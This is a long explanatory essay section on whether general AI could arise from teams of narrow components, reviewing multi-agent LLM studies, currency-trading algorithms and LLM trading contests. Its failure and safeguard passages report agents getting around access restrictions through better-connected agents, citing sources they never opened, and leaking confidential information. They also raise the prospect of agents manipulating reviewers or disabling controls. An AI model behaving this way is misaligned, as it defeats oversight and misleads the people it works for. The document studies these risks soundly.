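HuggingGPT, which Yongliang Shen and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Microsoft built in 2023, replaced the fixed order of steps with a general model. Its specialists came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A user might ask for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a boy in a photograph, along with a spoken description. The system handled such a request in four steps:

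1. ChatGPT divided the request into smaller tasks and noted which ones depended on the results of others. Here the tasks were to find the boy's pose, generate the picture, describe it and read the description aloud.
2. For each task, the system found models of the right type and ranked them by number of downloads. ChatGPT then chose one after reading descriptions of the top few.
3. The chosen models did their tasks, each receiving any earlier results it needed.
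4. ChatGPT wrote a reply based on the results.

Shen and colleagues had people judge how well the system handled 130 requests. It succeeded on 63% of them when the language model GPT-3.5 was the coordinator. With the smaller models Vicuna and Alpaca as coordinators, it succeeded on only 16% and 7%. All three coordinators could call on the same specialists, so good specialists were of little use without a coordinator that could interpret the request correctly.

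The test didn't compare HuggingGPT with a single model given the same amount of computing. At the time, ChatGPT couldn't process or generate images, so it couldn't have done many of the tasks alone. Later general models could process pictures and speech directly, which removed the need for several of HuggingGPT's specialist models.

### One agent or several?

An agent is usually a language model working in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Most teams that developers build now have members that are more general than narrow systems. The members are often copies of one general model, or close relatives of it, with different instructions. One copy might be told to read company filings and another to check the arithmetic. The success of such a team is only weak evidence that a library of narrow systems would work, because each member could attempt any of the jobs.

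A team also tends to do more computing than a single agent, and that alone can improve results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this effect from the effect of working as a team. They gave single agents and small teams the same tools and instructions, and aimed for equal computing budgets. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest.

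The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for two of the four kinds of team tested. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them.

| Type of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
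| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Teams whose members debated each other did slightly better than a single agent on web research and office tasks. Across all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. This average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Without financial analysis, teams would have done about 15% worse than single agents.

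The agents' records suggest why the results differed so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. None had to wait for the others, and the lead agent then combined their findings. An agent working alone searched one source after another and covered less.

In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the supplies, so the team used much of its budget on messages it didn't need.

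Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, since there is less to gain. This may explain the results for fixing software, but 45% is at best a rough guide. On office tasks, single agents scored well above 45%, but debating teams still did slightly better. The centralised team did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, even though single agents scored below 45% there. With only six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from other differences between the tasks.

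They estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

It is also unclear whether the computing budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched total tokens, but they also report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralised team. Since the two had similar success rates, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams did no better on average even with a larger budget.

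Coordination also becomes more expensive as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns, *T*, taken by a team of *n* agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

"Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems" predicts that a team of six agents would take about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157, while a single agent took 7.2 on average. These predictions are partly extrapolation, because most of the teams tested were smaller. A library of 1,000 components might avoid this problem by calling only three of them for a given task. But if a task required many components to exchange information, the messages could take more computation than the work itself.

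### A research team that spent more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much larger gain for the system behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the research, gives parts of it to other agents working in parallel, and decides whether their findings are sufficient. A final agent adds the citations. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the other agents, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own research test. This gain is relative, so a score of 30%, for example, would rise to 57%.

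In one task, the system had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. This is the same kind of task as the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study, because finding one company's board members doesn't depend on finding another's.

The team and the single agent did not use equal amounts of computing in this comparison. Anthropic says that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team typically uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help the system use enough tokens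 on a problem.

A team can still be useful for this because each agent can read many pages and pass on a summary, so together they can cover more text than one model can process at once. But this is a way of getting more work out of general models. Liao and colleagues' theoretical argument for specialists doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each specialist has learned different parameters for its own task, whereas copies of one model share the same parameters.

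The agents also needed a lot of help from engineers to divide the work. Early versions sometimes created 50 agents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then wrote rules for the lead agent, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. They also advised against using such teams for work whose parts depend closely on one another, including most programming.

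Teams can also combine different models instead of using copies of one. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of a strong model. Mixed teams that debated gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members. These results don't show how a team with complementary skills would perform, because some models in the mixed teams were simply weaker and none was a specialist like a chess engine.

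### Training the coordinator

Most of these lead agents were general models following written instructions. NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra, which Hongjin Su and colleagues presented in November 2025, instead trained a small language model with 8 billion parameters to coordinate. The model learned by trial and error, earning rewards for correct answers, for keeping cost and delay low, and for using the tools the user preferred.

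Training helped because untrained coordinators delegated badly. When Su and colleagues asked GPT-5 to coordinate, it gave 98% of the work to itself or a smaller version of itself. The trained coordinator spread the work more widely and scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. It was also about 2.5 times as efficient.

This is good evidence that a coordinator can be weaker than the systems it directs, but it gives less support to the idea of a library of narrow systems. Some of those systems were narrow, including a web search tool and language models specialised in mathematics and programming. But the coordinator was a language model with broad general training, and it could also send hard questions to GPT-5. A clearer test would remove the general models from its tools and measure how much it could still do.

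Training from the same starting point can also produce teams that collaborate differently, because training involves chance. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of teams that learn how to organise themselves, reports each result over three separate runs for this reason. A developer who had tested a team thoroughly would therefore have to test it again after retraining, even if nothing in the library had changed.

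### How teams fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues set out to learn why teams often do little better than single agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), they first studied 150 records of teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. They then used a language model to look for these in more than 1,600 records from seven systems, whose members were general models playing different roles. The failures fell into three groups:

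- About 44% came from the design of the system. Agents repeated steps they had already completed, for example, or didn't know when to stop.
- About 32% came from poor cooperation. In one case, an agent knew that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't tell the agent trying to log in, which kept failing and never asked why.
- About 24% came from poor checking. One team wrote a chess program and confirmed that it would run, but didn't check that it followed the rules of chess.

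The study didn't count how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks. Single agents also repeat steps and check their work badly, so some of these failures have little to do with teamwork.

Other failures can happen only in a group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents had to estimate a probability together. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In a third, the agents settled near the midpoint of their individual estimates.

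Better models have not removed these problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files, passwords and tools that the others couldn't see. This arrangement resembles a market of separately built components more than a team inside one program does, although the agents were again general models. The study didn't compare the teams with single agents given equal computing, because no agent could finish a task alone.

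The agents had a directory of the others but often contacted nobody unless their instructions said who held a missing document. One agent working on a competition case reported that it had not received an expert's report, although another agent in the directory had it. Agents could also be wrong about their own abilities. One said it could not access the web because its browser was switched off, but it could have fetched pages with a short script. These routing failures happened even though all the agents could read plain descriptions of one another.

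Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, an agent cited "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of those outlets. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only when the system's rules required it, for instance through an automatic comparison of two results. A library that ran long chains would therefore need such checks built in.

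More agents didn't necessarily help. In 180 contract negotiations, teams of four scored lower than teams of two. In 73 of 175 valid agreements from another set of negotiations, the two sides filed matching contracts but missed terms that would have made one side better off without hurting the other.

A team could also get a good final score despite a failure. In a dispute over poor service, the supplier's agent and the customer's agent agreed on a payment of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, even though the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the problem.

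It isn't clear whether a team depends more on its lead agent or on its other members. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that replacing the lead agent changed scores much more than replacing the specialists. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, strong members mattered more than a strong lead. The results may differ because the studies measured success differently. Shekkizhar and colleagues' scoring favoured long final documents, which the lead agent wrote, while success in the web tests depended on finding the right information.

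### Recognising a general team

It might not be obvious when a team of agents had become general. A company can test a single new model before releasing it, but a network of agents may belong to thousands of owners and change every day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of mental work to count as general. They would also watch for groups of agents that form stable, close connections, and measure how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They accept that there may be no clear moment when a network becomes general, in which case monitors would have to follow a trend.

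Whether an agent can solve a task alone depends partly on how much computing it can use. The single agent that failed to find all the board members might have succeeded with four times as many tokens. A fair test would therefore let the team's best agent, working alone, use as many tokens as the whole team.

Chance makes it harder to judge whether a team can solve tasks that none of its members could solve alone. If each of three agents has a 30% chance of solving a task, all three will fail about a third of the time. A team that then succeeds may have done so only because it made a fourth attempt. Testers would have to give each agent the task many times before concluding that none could solve it alone.

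There are also too many possible teams to test. Twenty agents can form more than a million different groups of two or more, and a network might contain millions of agents. Testing only the groups that already work together would miss any that a new coordinator might form soon afterward.

A team can also meet the first part of the criterion without being general. Watson's components together answered quiz questions that none could answer alone, but they could do little else. Watson fails the requirement to cover many kinds of work, though how many kinds are enough depends on the definition of AGI. If "general" refers to coverage, a network could meet the whole criterion and still be unable to learn anything new. Only testing it on unfamiliar tasks would reveal this.

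Human involvement also makes it harder to tell how much of a network's general ability comes from its AI agents. The agents might pay a person to inspect a building or give an expert opinion. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work while people did only narrow jobs. If people decided what to do and noticed the mistakes, much of the general ability would come from them.

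Networks of agents may still matter if single agents become general first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AGI to systems more capable than large human organisations. Such a group could be extremely powerful without being evidence that general ability can come from narrow parts, because its members would already be general.

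### Safeguards for a group

Testing each agent separately can't replace testing the whole system, because it can miss what the agents can do together. One agent may have no Internet access and another may be harmless when it follows ordinary requests, but the first can ask the second to fetch something for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents get around restrictions by going through others with more access. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which examines the role of human judgement in autonomous systems, points out that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers that each work as designed.

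Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, in the hope that a failure in one won't affect the others. The first is a controlled market in which every agent has a verified owner, people approve important actions before they affect the outside world, and trading stops automatically if activity rises too fast. The second requires each agent to meet safety standards, including having a reliable way to switch it off, before it can take part. The third uses independent monitors to look for sudden gains in the group's ability, using some measures the agents don't know about. The fourth consists of laws, insurance and international agreements that make someone responsible for harm.

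Most of these measures are untested at this scale, and some conflict. A market completely cut off from the outside world would be safer but much less useful. People may be unable to review thousands of requests an hour, and agents might learn to manipulate the reviewers. Strong central controls would create another danger, because anyone who captured them, including the group of agents itself, could turn them off.

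## Could a currency-trading program be one of the components?

Most of the agents in these teams were copies of general models. Currency-trading programs are much narrower, and companies already trust them with large sums of money. They show what a specialized program would add to a library and what the rest of the system would still have to do.

In the foreign-exchange market, banks, companies and investors exchange one currency for another. An American importer may need euros to pay a German supplier, or a Japanese pension fund may want dollars to buy American shares. The market has no central exchange, so customers trade mostly with large banks and other dealers, by phone or electronically. Turnover averaged $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, according to *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central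 banks own. That was 27% more than three years earlier, though about $1.5 trillion of the daily turnover came from a burst of trading after the United States announced new tariffs.

### Three jobs for a trading program

An execution algorithm carries out a decision that someone has already made. It receives an order to buy or sell a certain amount of a currency, splits the order into smaller ones, and tries to complete them at a good price.

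Other programs decide what to trade. A hedge fund's program might predict that the euro will rise over the next hour, buy euros and sell them later at a profit. This is harder because almost anything can move a currency. In *The Ultimate Money Machine* (Kelly, 2007), a magazine article about early AI on Wall Street, a software executive contrasts chess, whose rules never change, with markets, which respond to wars and hurricanes.

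A market-making program offers to buy and sell at the same time, at slightly different prices. Suppose it will buy euros at 1.0999 dollars and sell them at 1.1001. If it buys 10 million euros from one customer and sells 10 million to another, it earns $2,000. If it sells more than it buys, it can raise both prices to attract sellers and bring its holdings back towards zero.

The execution algorithm is closest to what Drexler meant by a service, because it does a bounded task for a client and then stops. The other two kinds of program keep running, hold currency of their own and trade for profit, so they are more like agents.

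BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) estimates that in 2020 execution algorithms handled 10–20% of spot trading, the immediate exchange of one currency for another. Among the users it surveyed, they handled about 32% of currency trading. Their use has probably grown since. For *FX Spotlight* (2026), the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 113 traders at investment firms and found that algorithms had become a dominant way of trading. Some of the traders put the share at "upwards of 90% of volume", according to FX Algo News's *Algos dominate FX execution as sophistication stands out, study finds* (2026). That figure comes from some investment firms, so it is weak evidence of the share across the whole market.

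Trading programs have also had measurable effects on prices. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used records that distinguished trades by computers from trades by people to examine how often prices allowed triangular arbitrage, which means making a profit by exchanging three currencies in a circle. If a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen, a euro should cost 165 yen. If it costs 165.10 yen, a trader can sell euros for yen, exchange the yen for dollars and buy back about 0.06% more euros than they sold.

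Computer trading made opportunities to profit from mismatched prices rarer, mainly because programs quickly accepted those prices. It also made very short-term price movements less predictable from the movements just before them. The programs tended to follow similar strategies, but Chaboud and colleagues found no harm to the market from this on average.

In a 2012 draft using data from 2003 to 2007, Chaboud and colleagues also found that people's trades explained more of the movement in exchange rates than computers' trades did. They concluded that people were still the better-informed traders. Computers were good at making prices consistent with one another, which takes much less knowledge of the world than judging what a currency is worth.

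### Buying 60 million euros in an hour

Suppose an American manufacturer has agreed to buy a factory in Spain and needs 60 million euros by 11:00. At 10:00 a euro costs 1.1000 dollars. A dealer offers to sell the firm the whole amount immediately at 1.1005, which would cost $30,000 more than the current market price. The firm uses an execution algorithm instead, which buys 1 million euros each minute and pays 1.1003 on average. The cost of delay and market impact is:

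$$\text{cost} = Q\,(\bar{P} - P_0) = 60{,}000{,}000 \times (1.1003 - 1.1000) = \$18{,}000$$

Q is the number of euros, P₀ is the starting price and P̄ is the average price paid. The cost is about 0.027% of the $66 million order, before the algorithm's fee.

Part of this cost may be market impact, the rise in price caused by the firm's own buying. The rest may come from delay, because the euro might have risen during the hour anyway. The firm can't tell from a single order how much each contributed. If the euro typically moves 0.1% in an hour, chance alone will typically shift the average price of such an order by about 0.06%, or $38,000. The algorithm could therefore execute the order well and still cost the firm more than the dealer's offer would have.

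The BIS report describes a trade-off between three aims: keeping market impact low, limiting the risk that the price will move, and being sure of completing the order. No algorithm can do best on all three. The main types would handle the firm's order differently:

| Type | How it would buy the euros | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sliced | Buys about 1 million each minute | Doesn't react to the market |
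| Percentage of volume | Buys a fixed share of what the market is trading | May not finish within the hour |
| Tracker | Offers to buy near the best current price and waits for sellers | The price may rise while it waits |
| Sweeping | Immediately takes every offer below a price limit | Can push the price up sharply |
| Implementation shortfall | Speeds up or slows down to balance impact against risk | Depends on good estimates of both |

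The earliest currency algorithms followed fixed schedules, which other traders could easily detect. Later ones varied the size and timing of their orders, and by the mid-2010s some adjusted to market conditions as they traded. One trader in the 2026 study described an algorithm that buys more slowly while the price is falling and faster when it starts to rise.

Each algorithm also contains its own router. In 2020 traders could connect to more than 75 venues, so the program had to choose where to send each small order. It could compare prices, the amounts on offer and how often earlier orders had succeeded at each venue. But no program has data on the whole market. BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) reports that dealers match more than 80% of their customers' trades inside their own systems.

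Machine learning had a small role in these programs in 2020. Developers mostly used it to adjust settings before trading began or to choose among a few permitted actions. They found its decisions hard to explain and test, and it hadn't yet done much better than older methods. By 2026, most of the investment firms that Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed were still beginning to explore AI for trading.

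The algorithm's inputs from the firm are:

- the two currencies, whether to buy or sell, and the amount
- the start and finish times
- the type of algorithm and how urgently it should trade
- the worst price the firm will accept
- the venues it may use

The program receives current market prices, the amounts available at those prices, and the results of its own earlier orders. It can use these to estimate how much the price is moving.

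Its outputs are:

- small orders, each with an amount, a price, a time and a venue
- cancellations of orders that it no longer wants
- a running record of how much it has bought and at what prices
- a final report with the average price, the cost compared with a benchmark, and any amount it failed to buy

These inputs and outputs make the algorithm easy for other software to use. None of them contains any information about the factory.

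### How it would fit into a library

In a fixed library, the algorithm would be an almost ideal component, because the router would only have to recognise a request to exchange currency and pass on the details in the right format. But the algorithm would add just one task. If the library could already do 1,000 of 2,000 equally common tasks, its coverage would rise from 50% to 50.05%. A second execution algorithm from another bank might do the same task better, but it wouldn't increase coverage.

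Traders already have small libraries of this kind. An "algorithm wheel" is a program that distributes orders among algorithms from different providers, using data on how well each has performed. The selection problem is the same as SATzilla's, but the results are much noisier. Suppose one algorithm saves $5,000 per order on average compared with another, while chance typically shifts the cost of each order by $38,000. The wheel would need about 460 orders with each algorithm before the difference stood out clearly from chance. A SAT solver either solves a problem or doesn't, so each result provides more information for choosing between solvers.

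In a composable library, the algorithm could handle one step in buying the factory. One component could read the contract, another could work out when the payment was due, the algorithm could buy the euros, and a fourth component could send them to the seller. But the algorithm could not check whether it had been given the right amount to buy. If the first component misread 6.0 million euros as 60 million, the algorithm would buy ten times too much, even though it might get a good price. A limit on order size would prevent this only if someone had set it below 60 million.

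A growing library would need to reuse the algorithm's method in components for other tasks. For example, a firm that needs a lot of space on cargo ships might also avoid pushing up the price by booking a little at a time with several carriers. The general in Gick and Holyoak's story does something similar when he sends small groups of soldiers down many roads. A person who understood why splitting the currency order worked could try the same approach with freight. The algorithm can't, because its code represents only currency prices and orders, not ships or delivery dates.

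Engineers can make this kind of transfer themselves. They based the first currency-trading algorithms on share-trading algorithms that had existed for several years. But transfer can be difficult even between closely related products. Traders in the 2026 study thought that algorithms were still ineffective for non-deliverable forwards, contracts that pay the difference between an agreed exchange rate and a later one, because too few people trade them. A library that could adapt the method to freight would need another component with knowledge of both markets.

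### What a broader agent would have to supply

Now suppose the Spanish seller withdraws from the deal at 10:30. The algorithm continues to buy, and by 11:00 the firm has another 30 million euros that it doesn't need. Many algorithms have a kill switch that stops them if they malfunction or the market behaves strangely, but here the algorithm and the market are both behaving normally. Someone or something else has to recognize that the cancelled purchase makes the currency order unnecessary.

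In a library run by a general model, the model could do this. It would have to supply five things:

- The purpose: the firm needs the euros to pay for a factory.
- Limits: the model has to set the largest amount, the worst acceptable price and the deadline, based on how much risk the firm can take.
- Context: the firm may already have 20 million euros in another account, or a central bank may be about to announce a change in interest rates.
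- Checking: the model has to confirm that the amount matches the contract, that the euros have arrived and that the cost was reasonable.
- A reason to stop: the seller may withdraw, the payment date may change or the firm may find a cheaper way to pay.

These don't always require general intelligence. For routine payments, an ordinary accounting program could cancel the currency order whenever someone cancels the invoice. Broader understanding matters when the reason to stop comes in a form nobody planned for, such as a lawyer's email saying that the sale may have to wait.

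In Euromoney's *AI and FX*, Thomas Friesleben of the trading firm StoneX Pro imagines a similar division of work. He suggests that an AGI could understand a trader's goals, strategies and risk tolerance, and use this to give personalized advice. Narrow AI, he says, already carries out some orders and monitors currencies.

Algorithms can also take over some smaller decisions. By 2020 one provider was considering a single algorithm that would take only the broad objective as input, such as the amount and the urgency, and determine everything else. This would make the component easier to call, but it would still have no information about the factory.

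The computer scientist Michael Kearns warned about leaving out the broader judgement in 2007, when he was working on AI for the bank Lehman Brothers. He told Kelly that people can quickly sense when something is going wrong in a market and stop trading, but that a completely automated system might not, and could suffer a catastrophic loss.

### A forecasting network and a language model

In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), researchers connected with the BIS, combined a narrow financial program with a general model. They used a neural network to forecast stress in the currency market and a language model to look for possible causes in the news. The system was designed to monitor the market, not to trade in it.

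The network predicts how far the price of euros in yen will stray from the price implied by exchanging euros for dollars and dollars for yen. Traders can normally profit from such a gap and so close it within seconds. Large or frequent gaps are therefore a sign that the market isn't working properly. The combined system works as follows:

1. Each day, the network receives more than 100 financial measurements, such as bond yields, share prices and the gaps for other currencies.
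2. It gives each measurement a weight according to how useful it seems for the forecast. The weights can change from day to day.
3. It forecasts the average size of the euro-yen gaps over a 20-day period that begins 60 business days later.
4. If the forecast is high, an analyst looks at which measurements have unusually large weights.
5. The analyst gives a language model a collection of news articles, names those measurements and asks what a financial supervisor should watch.

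Before making its forecast, the network scales each measurement like this:

$$\tilde{x}_m = x_m \, \frac{w_m}{\max_j w_j}$$

Here x is the measurement, w is its weight and x̃ is the value the network uses. If three measurements have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the network keeps the first unchanged and reduces the second to 60% of its value and the third to 40%. An analyst can read these weights directly, which is unusual for a neural network. They show which measurements influenced the forecast, but not what was happening in the world to make those measurements important.

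Aquilina and colleagues trained the network on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the following three and a half years. Its forecasts rose before the banking crisis of March 2023, although none of its measurements came directly from the banking sector. Across the test period, the forecasts explained about 53% of the variation in the size of the gaps.

However, a much simpler method had smaller errors. It predicted future gaps from past ones, and in practice mostly assumed they would not change. It also did better on ten dates of known market stress, when a warning would have been most useful. The difference in error was 39% of the standard deviation of the gaps during the test period, though Aquilina and colleagues call it small.

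The network was better at predicting when the gaps would grow than how large they would be. On average, when its forecast doubled from 0.010 to 0.020 yen, the actual figure rose only from about 0.009 to 0.013. An analyst could correct for this bias, but only after seeing enough results to measure it. The network also failed to predict the market stress at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, even though that period was in its training data. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the cause was outside the financial system.

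For the news search, the researchers chose the sharp rise in US government bond yields in October 2023. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 articles from the first half of July 2023, told it which measurements the network had marked as important, and asked for three developments to watch. The first it listed was disagreement about what the US central bank would do next, which was relevant to the October rise.

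This was a single example, and Aquilina and colleagues chose the event knowing what had happened. They say Gemini's training data ended in early 2023 and so couldn't have included the outcome. But Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, so the training data may have included the event.

It is also unclear how much the network helped the language model. In a policy summary, Aquilina and colleagues write that naming the important measurements works much better than asking for a summary of all the financial news, but they don't report a test of the same articles with and without the network's hints. In another example, they gave a language model news from just before the market turmoil of August 2024, with no hints from the network. It still identified the main danger that a stronger yen could force investors to abandon trades they had financed by borrowing yen.

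The combination is a small composable library coordinated by a person. The network makes forecasts from years of daily measurements but can't read the news. Adding a language model that can read it allows the system to suggest an explanation for a statistical warning, which the network couldn't do alone. The language model is a general system and supplies the breadth, while the analyst decides when to call it, what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Aquilina and colleagues also recommend using language models to support human judgement in this kind of work, not to replace it.

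### Could trading software itself become general?

*The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay on how the first superintelligence might arise, gives trading programs a much larger role. It describes the stock market as a network of people and machines that try to put the world's money to its best use. In its scenario, the machines do more of this work as they improve, until a very intelligent AI spread across many countries does most of it.

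The essay gives several reasons to expect a currency-trading program to be one of the components. Trading well requires a sophisticated understanding of the world, and traders compete constantly, so they gain by noticing what others have missed. Profit is a clear measure of success, and it can also fund the program's development. The essay's example is James Simons, a mathematician whose hedge fund used computers to trade and who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007.

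These reasons combine how much money a program makes with how many kinds of task it can do, but a program can make a lot of money by doing only one kind. For example, a hypothetical market-making program that earns $10 on every million euros it trades, and trades 50 billion euros a day, would make $500,000 a day, or $125 million over 250 trading days. It could double its profit by trading twice as much, without learning to do anything else, such as explain what a euro is for.

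Profit is a useful measure of success in trading, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. The market-making program would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, as Deep Blue does. Profit is also an unreliable guide to trading skill, because traders can get lucky. A system that learned only from its profits would need a great many trades to distinguish skill from luck.

The argument from competition is stronger. If elections, droughts and wars all affect prices, a program that understands them should have an advantage, so competition could push trading programs towards broader knowledge. But a firm can also gain an advantage by being faster, paying lower fees or finding a better place to trade, and these may be cheaper than a better understanding of politics. The programs that Chaboud and colleagues studied removed arbitrage opportunities by comparing three exchange rates, without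 needing to know why any of them had changed.

A trading firm can now make its system more general by adding a language model, but the new ability would come from the language model's training, most of which has nothing to do with trading.

The essay could answer that the intelligence belongs to the whole market rather than to any one program, but the market would still depend on participants who understood their own work, like the firms in Hayek's tin example. A currency-trading program could help pay for a new ability without having that ability itself.

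Skill at programming offers a more direct route to new abilities than skill at trading does, because it can be used to build almost any other kind of software, including trading programs. The essay, however, also treats programming as an "implementation detail", because programs still need a problem to work on.

Trading profits can still help fund general AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which develops general language models, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used computers to trade shares. High-Flyer's profits helped pay for DeepSeek's researchers and chips, but the models got their general abilities from training on large amounts of text and code.

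## What happens when a general AI agent trades?

General AI models have traded real money in several public contests, and most have lost money. In these contests a language model decides what to buy or sell, and ordinary software places the orders. Live trading is a fairer test than replaying old prices, which a model may have learned from its training data.

### Alpha Arena

The research lab Nof1 started the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, in October 2025. As Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising or falling and borrow to make the bet larger. Every two or three minutes, each model received the same instructions, recent market data and the state of its own account. It had no access to news or other tools. It could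 open a bet, close one or do nothing, and the software sent its decision to the exchange.

In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet that bitcoin would rise from about $108,000. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the account, and Claude set it to close at a profit if bitcoin reached $111,000. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Claude reviewed the position 443 times and kept it each time, until bitcoin reached that price and the software closed the trade. Bitcoin had risen by less than 3%, but the profit before fees was about $1,800, or 18% of the account.

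These large bets also produced large losses. The table compares the returns reported in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, with returns calculated from the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Return (Sina) | Return (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
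| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

The two sources disagree about the individual losses, but both imply that the average account lost between 28% and 30%.

Each model had only one run, which lasted 17 days, and Sina notes that the contest had no comparison with simply holding bitcoin. That is too little to separate skill from luck. Suppose a trader with no skill always holds positions worth five times the account, in a currency that typically moves 2% a day. The account will typically move 10% a day. Ignoring fees and compounding, its typical gain or loss over 17 days is:

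$$10\% \times \sqrt{17} \approx 41\%$$

The best of six such traders would gain about 52% on average, so Qwen's 22% is no evidence of skill. The losses are also weak evidence of incompetence, although fees probably caused part of them. In Nof1's early trials, the models made so many quick trades for tiny gains that fees dominated their results. During the contest, Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen made 43.

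The trials also showed how easily a model could misread its inputs. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in reverse, even though the instructions explained the order. At one point, GPT-5's output showed uncertainty about how to apply a phrase from its own trading plan.

In November 2025, Nof1 began another contest, Season 1.5, in which eight models traded tokens that tracked the prices of American technology shares. Each model had four $10,000 accounts: a baseline, one with strict limits on losses, one that showed the model its rivals' results, and one with no limit on borrowing. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the 32 together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% across its four accounts. Qwen, which had won the earlier contest with 43 trades, made 1,418 trades in a single account.

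Sina also cites Flat Circle's comparison of 11 such contests, in which the median model made money in only two. That is better evidence than any single contest, though a falling market could have affected several of them at once. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that the models were good at organising information but poor at deciding when to trade and how much to risk. A better execution algorithm wouldn't correct those mistakes.

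### How much depends on the model?

Academic tests have also found that general ability is a poor guide to trading results. LiveTradeBench (2025) followed 21 models for 50 trading days and found a gap between their scores on ordinary benchmarks and their performance as investors. In StockBench (2025), which used prices from after the models' training, most models struggled to beat simply buying and holding shares. In AI-Trader (2025), a live test, most models had poor returns and controlled risk badly.

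The software around a model may matter more than the choice of model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes live tests of four agent designs, including a simple single agent and one with a memory of past decisions. Changing the design affected the results more than changing the language model inside it.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) provides a much larger record, drawn from two commercial systems. It covers 3,505 accounts that traded users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a later group of more than 500 agents that traded perpetual futures. Users could write a strategy for their agent and set its risk level with a slider. The slider and other features of the software affected behaviour more than the written strategies did. Even the layout of a list affected the agents' choices, as they favoured options that just made the top three over those that just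 missed it.

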